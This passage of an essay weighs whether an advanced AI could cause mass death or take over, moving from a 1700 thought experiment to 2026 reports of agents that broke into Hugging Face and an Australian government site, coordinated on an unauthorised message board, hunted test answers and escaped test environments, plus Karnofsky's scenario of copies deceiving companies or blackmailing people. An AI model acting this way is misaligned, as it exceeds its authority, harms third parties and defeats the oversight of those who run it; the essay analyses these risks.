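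The owner would also be the person most exposed to the machine. An owner who consulted it for an hour every evening would spend more than 1,800 hours with it in five years. Nobody has run an experiment with anything close to that much exposure, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or grow. If the AI could win anyone's lasting loyalty, it would probably be the owner's, and a rich owner could then give orders on its behalf.

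Its strangeness could also give it authority, especially if it made predictions. Nongqawuse's predicted dates kept failing, but the laptop has an encyclopaedia that covers the next three centuries. In the spring of 1700 it could announce that the young Duke of Gloucester, second in line to the throne, would die in July. A correct prediction could attract believers, but a further prediction about the king could bring a charge of treason. The forecasts would become less accurate as the machine's influence changed events. Its eclipse predictions would stay reliable, but English astronomers could already predict eclipses.

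England was also less desperate than Xhosaland. In 1706 a group of Protestant refugees known as the French Prophets began going into trances in London. Their followers foretold that a dead member, Thomas Emes, would rise from his grave on 25 May 1708. A large crowd came to watch, but Emes did not rise, and the movement dwindled. People had come for the spectacle, and nobody had destroyed their crops. An AI trying to start a more harmful movement would probably have to wait for a famine, an epidemic or a disputed succession, and its hardware would have to last until then.

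### Why death is easier than control

An advanced AI would not have to wait for new technology to get a few people killed. In 1678 an English clergyman, Titus Oates, invented a Catholic plot to murder Charles II. Courts executed more than a dozen innocent men before the public stopped believing him. The lie worked without new technology because frightened people already wanted to believe it and judges had the power to act on it.

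Words can also cause mass death, as both movements show, but only when many people are ready to act on them and some organisation spreads the instructions. Most prophets never have both. When one does, a single decision can do the damage. A farming society lives on its last harvest, so if most people skip one sowing, they will go hungry even if they all change their minds a few months later. This is true whether or not they understood the message correctly, and whatever they hoped to achieve.

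Ruling people is harder than harming them because they have to keep obeying. Followers misunderstand orders, quarrel over who speaks for the founder and lose heart when promises fail. The Taiping leader Hong Xiuquan had an army, a capital and a claim to be God's son, but his deputy could still order him beaten. An AI could cause a famine even if its followers misunderstood half its instructions. To create a particular kind of society, it would have to correct them for decades, through an owner who had his own aims.

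A message could cause extinction only if it reached everyone and nobody ignored it. Even in the seven chiefdoms where the cattle-killing was strongest, about one man in six was still there at the end of 1857. An English pamphlet in 1700 could not have reached some peoples at all, and they would have gone on planting as usual.

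## The same AI in the connected world of 2026

A letter from London took about six months to reach China in 1700, and an email now takes about a second. Roughly six billion people, or three quarters of the world's population, use the internet. An AI with a network connection can therefore reach most of humanity, which no person or publication could do in 1700.

Suppose somebody connects the laptop from the river town to the internet in 2026. The model is as intelligent as it was in the town, but it can now look up facts it never stored, and it has far more control.

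| Task | River town in 1700 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the computer running | Solar panels, a mill or a stock of diesel | A wall socket, or rented computers elsewhere |
| Replace a failed chip | Impossible | An online order |
| Talk to a stranger | Only someone who comes to the house | Email, telephone, social media |
| Pay for work | Coins from the owner's purse | Bank transfer, cryptocurrency, freelance websites |
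| Operate a machine | Ask a smith or a miller | Networked factory equipment, vehicles and drones |
| Make a protein or a strand of DNA | Impossible | Laboratories that take orders |

Most of the options in the last column still require an account, a password or someone's approval. Banks check who their customers are, and many companies that make DNA screen their orders. But most of what the AI would need already exists, whereas the townspeople in 1700 would have had to make almost everything the model described to them. The AI's difficulty in 2026 is getting access to banks, laboratories and other things that belong to other people.

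An AI can also run as many copies at once. Yudkowsky and Soares guess, on the page *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* of their book's website, that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. If those copies did nothing but hold 14-minute conversations, they could have about 20 million a day and talk to everyone in England in three days. The single laptop in 1700 would have needed about 135 years to talk to England's much smaller population, even running day and night.

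### Agents that left their tests

An AI agent is a model that is given a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, and chooses its own steps. In 2026, agents from several companies entered other organisations' computers without permission, mostly while the companies were testing the agents.

The most serious known case took place in July. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that roughly 700 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that they were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that the company's investigators think they were looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five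 customer datasets, and it reported no effect on anything else its customers use.

On 18 June another OpenAI agent was researching public spending on health when it broke into an Australian government website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It also reached three other government systems. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* quotes Australia's prime minister as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The website holds only aggregate statistics, and the government keeps individual claims on separate systems. OpenAI took almost three months to notify the government.

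In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported similar behaviour in its own tests. Agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). Some of these actions affected real people, and in one case an agent pressured a person who maintained a piece of software. The rate comes from cybersecurity tests, so it is weak evidence of how often agents do this in ordinary use.

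OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected them. California sued the company on 16 November. The state says OpenAI admitted that it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by then. No court has tested the state's claims, and not every loss of control was necessarily a successful attack. Across the industry, the security company Manifold had counted 59 public incidents by the end of October, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them.

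The agents read data they weren't authorized to read and changed some websites, which their owners then had to clean up. They also altered a third party's database (Carlson, 2026, *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*). A model from Meta changed another company's internal systems. But none of these accounts mentions an injury or a damaged machine. California's lawsuit mentions power grids and hospitals only as possible targets of future attacks. According to Machine's *System shocks* (2026), people did physically sabotage Germany's power grid in late summer, at about the time researchers found 18,000 posts by apparent OpenAI agents on a German wiki.

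The lack of physical damage is only mildly reassuring, because the agents were looking for test answers and statistics, which didn't require breaking anything. Malicious software can damage equipment. Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and in 2015 hackers cut off the electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine. Teams of people prepared both attacks over many months, and nobody has publicly shown that an AI agent could do the same to a real power grid on its own.

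The incidents show that an AI can affect an organisation on the other side of the world without a body, money or a supply chain of its own. They also show that people can still intervene, though slowly. OpenAI contained the July agents and later scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because the model did not reliably stay within its assigned task.

### Ball's four obstacles

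Breaking into a website is a long way from taking over the world. Dean Ball thinks an AI would fail to take over even if it wanted to and nobody had given it any safeguards. He names four obstacles:

- **Capital.** A takeover would require money and equipment.
- **Complex systems.** The AI would have to deal with things such as economies, which even a superintelligence could not predict well.
- **Hidden knowledge.** It would need facts that people deliberately conceal and that nobody can deduce.
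- **Human oversight.** It would keep running into procedures in which people check what is happening.

Ball says his confidence comes from the combination of these obstacles and not from any one of them.

The 2026 incidents provide some evidence about three of the four. The July agents needed no capital because they ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense. Agents also obtained some hidden knowledge, including a research organisation's non-public data. But this knowledge was stored on computers, unlike the collective skill that Ball thinks nobody can extract from TSMC.

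The evidence on oversight is mixed. California alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes on 20 September that an agent had escaped its test environment, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. That is a long time for software that acts in seconds. The incidents provide almost no evidence about how agents handle complex systems, since none had to manage an economy or win a war.

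A simple calculation shows why the combination matters to Ball. If an AI had a 30 per cent chance of overcoming each obstacle, and the four were independent, its chance of overcoming all of them would be

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.8 per cent.

If the AI had an 80 per cent chance of overcoming each obstacle, its chance of overcoming all four would be 41 per cent. But the obstacles are probably not independent. An AI with plenty of money could hire experts, buy information and perhaps bribe the people who were supposed to supervise it, so overcoming one obstacle would make the others easier. It might also try more than once. With a hundred independent attempts at 0.8 per cent each, it would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a failed attempt would alarm people, who would make the next one harder.

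Alon's reply is that an AI only has to handle complex systems better than its opponents do. This applies to war as well as trade, since one side usually wins a war even though no general can predict it in detail. The reply is weaker if the opponents also have powerful AI systems.

Ball and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about speed. Ball writes that he would support a ban on AI development if he thought an AI could go from today's science to working molecular machines overnight. He thinks it could not, because experiments take time and money. For the same reason, he has promoted automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel, and he says he has written them into public policy. If governments build such laboratories, an AI that gained access to them would face less of the delay his argument depends on.

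In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, accuses people who fear such AI of an "omnipotence" fallacy, the assumption that superior calculating ability would give a machine unlimited physical power. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers power directly from intelligence, and the computer in 1700 is a good counterexample. But a takeover would not require unlimited power, and Pizarro did not have it when he captured Atahualpa.

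### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that around 2036 a company develops an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He estimates how much computation it would need from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared the computing needs of AI with those of brains. Training such a system takes far more computation than running one copy, so the computers that trained it could then run a great many copies.

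Round figures show how this works. If training takes 10³⁰ calculations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second, the same amount of computing would run

10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 320 million copies for a year.

Karnofsky's own estimate is several hundred million copies. That is more than a thousand times Google's workforce and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers. He suggests imagining an equally large population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them even though they would have no bodies here.

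The number of copies today is much smaller. Yudkowsky and Soares estimated 200,000 copies of GPT-5 for 2025, about 1/1,600 of the number calculated above, and GPT-5 could not do everything a remote worker can. The copies also run on a company's computers, and the company can switch them off.

Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but he expects a large population of AIs to find a way round it. They might deceive the company about what its servers were doing, or persuade, pay or blackmail people to rent property where the AIs could run safely. The July agents did something slightly similar when they used an unauthorised message board to organise on OpenAI's own systems. But they had no computers of their own, so they could not continue after OpenAI stopped them.

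Many companies and governments will have AI systems, so rival systems might keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if the systems worked together against people. His essay assumes that they would, in order to explore what would happen. The July agents did work together, but they came from one company and were taking the same test. Systems trained by competing companies for different tasks might have much less reason to cooperate.

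### Borrowing a civilisation

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would have to grow into a whole civilisation before it could be dangerous, because a company can copy a trained AI in minutes, whereas it takes decades to raise and educate a person. They also think an AI could use human infrastructure until it no longer needed people. For instance, it could take control of existing robots and have them build better robot factories, or use existing laboratories to develop its own biotechnology.

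Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans started out naked on the savannah and built a technological civilisation, so a superintelligence that starts with our industry should find the job easier. It surely would, but the example doesn't suggest it would be quick, since our species took about 300,000 years. Even with modern industry, the lithography technology used to print the most advanced chips took about three decades to go from early laboratory images to producing chips for a phone. Throughout such a period, an AI would depend on people to keep the power stations and factories running, whether or not they knew what they were helping it do.

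### Power, repairs and replacement chips

AI systems would be self-sufficient if they could keep themselves powered, repaired and replaced without human labour. No existing AI is close to this.

In 2023, four researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, argued in the magazine *Noema* that this dependence made a rogue superintelligence very unlikely to exterminate us. To operate without people, it would need automated mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres, and a way to lay its own internet cables. They expected robotics to keep developing more slowly than software, which would give people many chances to intervene. Until all this was automated, they wrote, a superintelligence would presumably try to preserve humanity, because we would be as essential to it as oxygen-producing plants are to us.

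Robots still do only a small part of the world's physical work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024, roughly one for every 770 workers. Most of them stand in one place and repeat a few movements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper that forecasts very fast progress, compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person", but said they were improving rapidly.

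If everyone died tomorrow, the world's computers would soon be in much the same position as the data centre in 1700. Electricity grids would probably fail within days or weeks without their staff, and a typical data centre has enough generator fuel for about 12 hours. A small computer with its own solar panels might run for years, but nobody could replace a broken cable.

An AI that prepared in advance could last much longer. Faulty GPUs interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training run at a yearly rate equal to about 6 per cent of the GPUs in use. At that rate, an AI with 10,000 GPUs would need about 600 replacements a year, and 20,000 spares might last around thirty years if they did not deteriorate in storage. With their servers and cooling, 10,000 GPUs of the kind Meta used would draw about 15 MW, which a large modern solar farm with batteries could supply. So the AI would not have to be fully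 self-sufficient when people disappeared. But it would need enough capable robots to maintain the site and rebuild a chip industry before the spares ran out, which looks hopeless with today's robots.

For an AI that wants to go on existing, killing everyone in 2026 would therefore be close to suicide. But this protects people less than Richards and colleagues suggest, because an AI could depend on people and still rule them. The Mamluks ruled Egypt for centuries while its peasants fed them. People depend on plants for oxygen, yet they have cut down whole forests. An AI could also cooperate while it needed human workers and turn against them later.

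### A century of progress in ten years

The protection lasts only until machines can do the work, so it matters how soon that could happen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. That period would begin once AI systems could together do about as much research as all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is fairly likely to reach that point within twenty years and could do so much sooner.

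They compare the growth of human research effort, about 4 per cent a year, with growth in the number of AI systems that could run at a given level of ability. When they wrote, that number was growing about 25-fold a year, because the available computing power was growing 2.5-fold and the computing power needed to run each system was falling tenfold. Even if growth slowed to fivefold a year after AI caught up with human researchers, AI research effort would increase about ten-million-fold in a decade.

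Making a century of progress in a decade would take much less than that, but it would still take more than ten times as many researchers, because each discovery tends to make the next one harder. Over an ordinary century, human research effort would have to grow about 50-fold, or 4 per cent a year, just to keep progress steady. Going ten times as fast at the end of that century would therefore take about 500 times today's effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse get a similar figure, 600, from a more detailed model. Researchers who work in parallel also duplicate some of each other's work. If a hundred times the effort made progress only ten times as fast, my rough figure would rise from 500 to 5,000, still far below ten million.

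MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the need for experiments, equipment and physical labour would slow research down. They allow for this by assuming that a century of progress would take 10,000 times the research effort instead of about 1,000, but they don't derive that tenfold allowance from data. Their cautious forecast is a ten-million-fold increase in one part of the paper and a ten-billion-fold increase in another, but both are far above 10,000.

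They argue that the physical delays are manageable. Slow fields would not hold back fast ones, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug trials took as long as ever. AI researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into planning the remaining experiments. With so much to gain, companies would build more laboratories and run more tests in parallel.

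People who expect bottlenecks, as Ball does, can reply that if a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for tests, an AI that cut the thinking time to nothing would only double the project's speed. To go ten times as fast, the project would also have to cut the waiting to a fifth of its original length. Better choices of what to test could sometimes achieve that, as Luuk's model suggests, but a crop still takes a season to grow, and a trial of a drug's effects over five years still takes five years.

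*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a good case that progress would speed up a great deal on average, but AI self-sufficiency depends more on progress in a few physical fields. If ten years brought a century of progress in mathematics but little in robotics or chipmaking, AI systems would still depend on people almost as much as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robotics to advance quickly too, because controlling a robot is largely a software problem. They accept that people would have to help build the first capable robots, so the change would start gradually.

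Building enough robots would also take time. Matching the number of people with jobs would take almost ten doublings of today's stock of industrial robots. That stock grew by about 9 per cent in 2024, and at that rate ten doublings would take around 80 years. If it doubled every year, ten doublings would take ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could eventually double every few years or even every few months, once robots build most of the robots. A self-sufficient AI might need far fewer robots than there are workers, since it would not have to feed or house anybody.

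### An AI that does not need to survive

An AI's dependence on people restrains it only if it plans to go on existing and understands what keeps it running. Many dangerous systems would do neither. An AI whose only goal was to finish a task by Friday would have no reason to care whether the power stayed on after that. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to do well in a test, and they would have done the same damage even if OpenAI had deleted them the next day.

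Richards and colleagues accept that AI could cause enormous numbers of deaths without being superintelligent, for example if a flawed system controlled nuclear weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The computers had no goals and very little intelligence, but their mistake could have done far more harm than any machine's mistake in 1700, because they were connected to people who could order a nuclear attack.

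An epidemic would also continue without the AI, because a disease spreads without instructions. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth if nobody had prepared for it. Somebody would first have to make the pathogen, and the laboratory trial with novices suggests that advice alone did not get most beginners very far in 2025. A trained biologist, or an automated laboratory that accepted an AI's orders, would have less difficulty.

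A person who misuses an AI may not care about surviving. In 1995 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but it had earlier tried and failed to cause mass deaths with anthrax. An AI without robots or a chip factory of its own could still make such a group much more dangerous by correcting its mistakes.

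Killing everyone would still be much harder than killing millions. A pathogen would have to reach remote islands, submarines and research stations in Antarctica, and people who saw it coming would isolate themselves. An AI that did not care about its own survival could start such an attack without being self-sufficient, but it could not hunt for survivors if it stopped working when the power failed.
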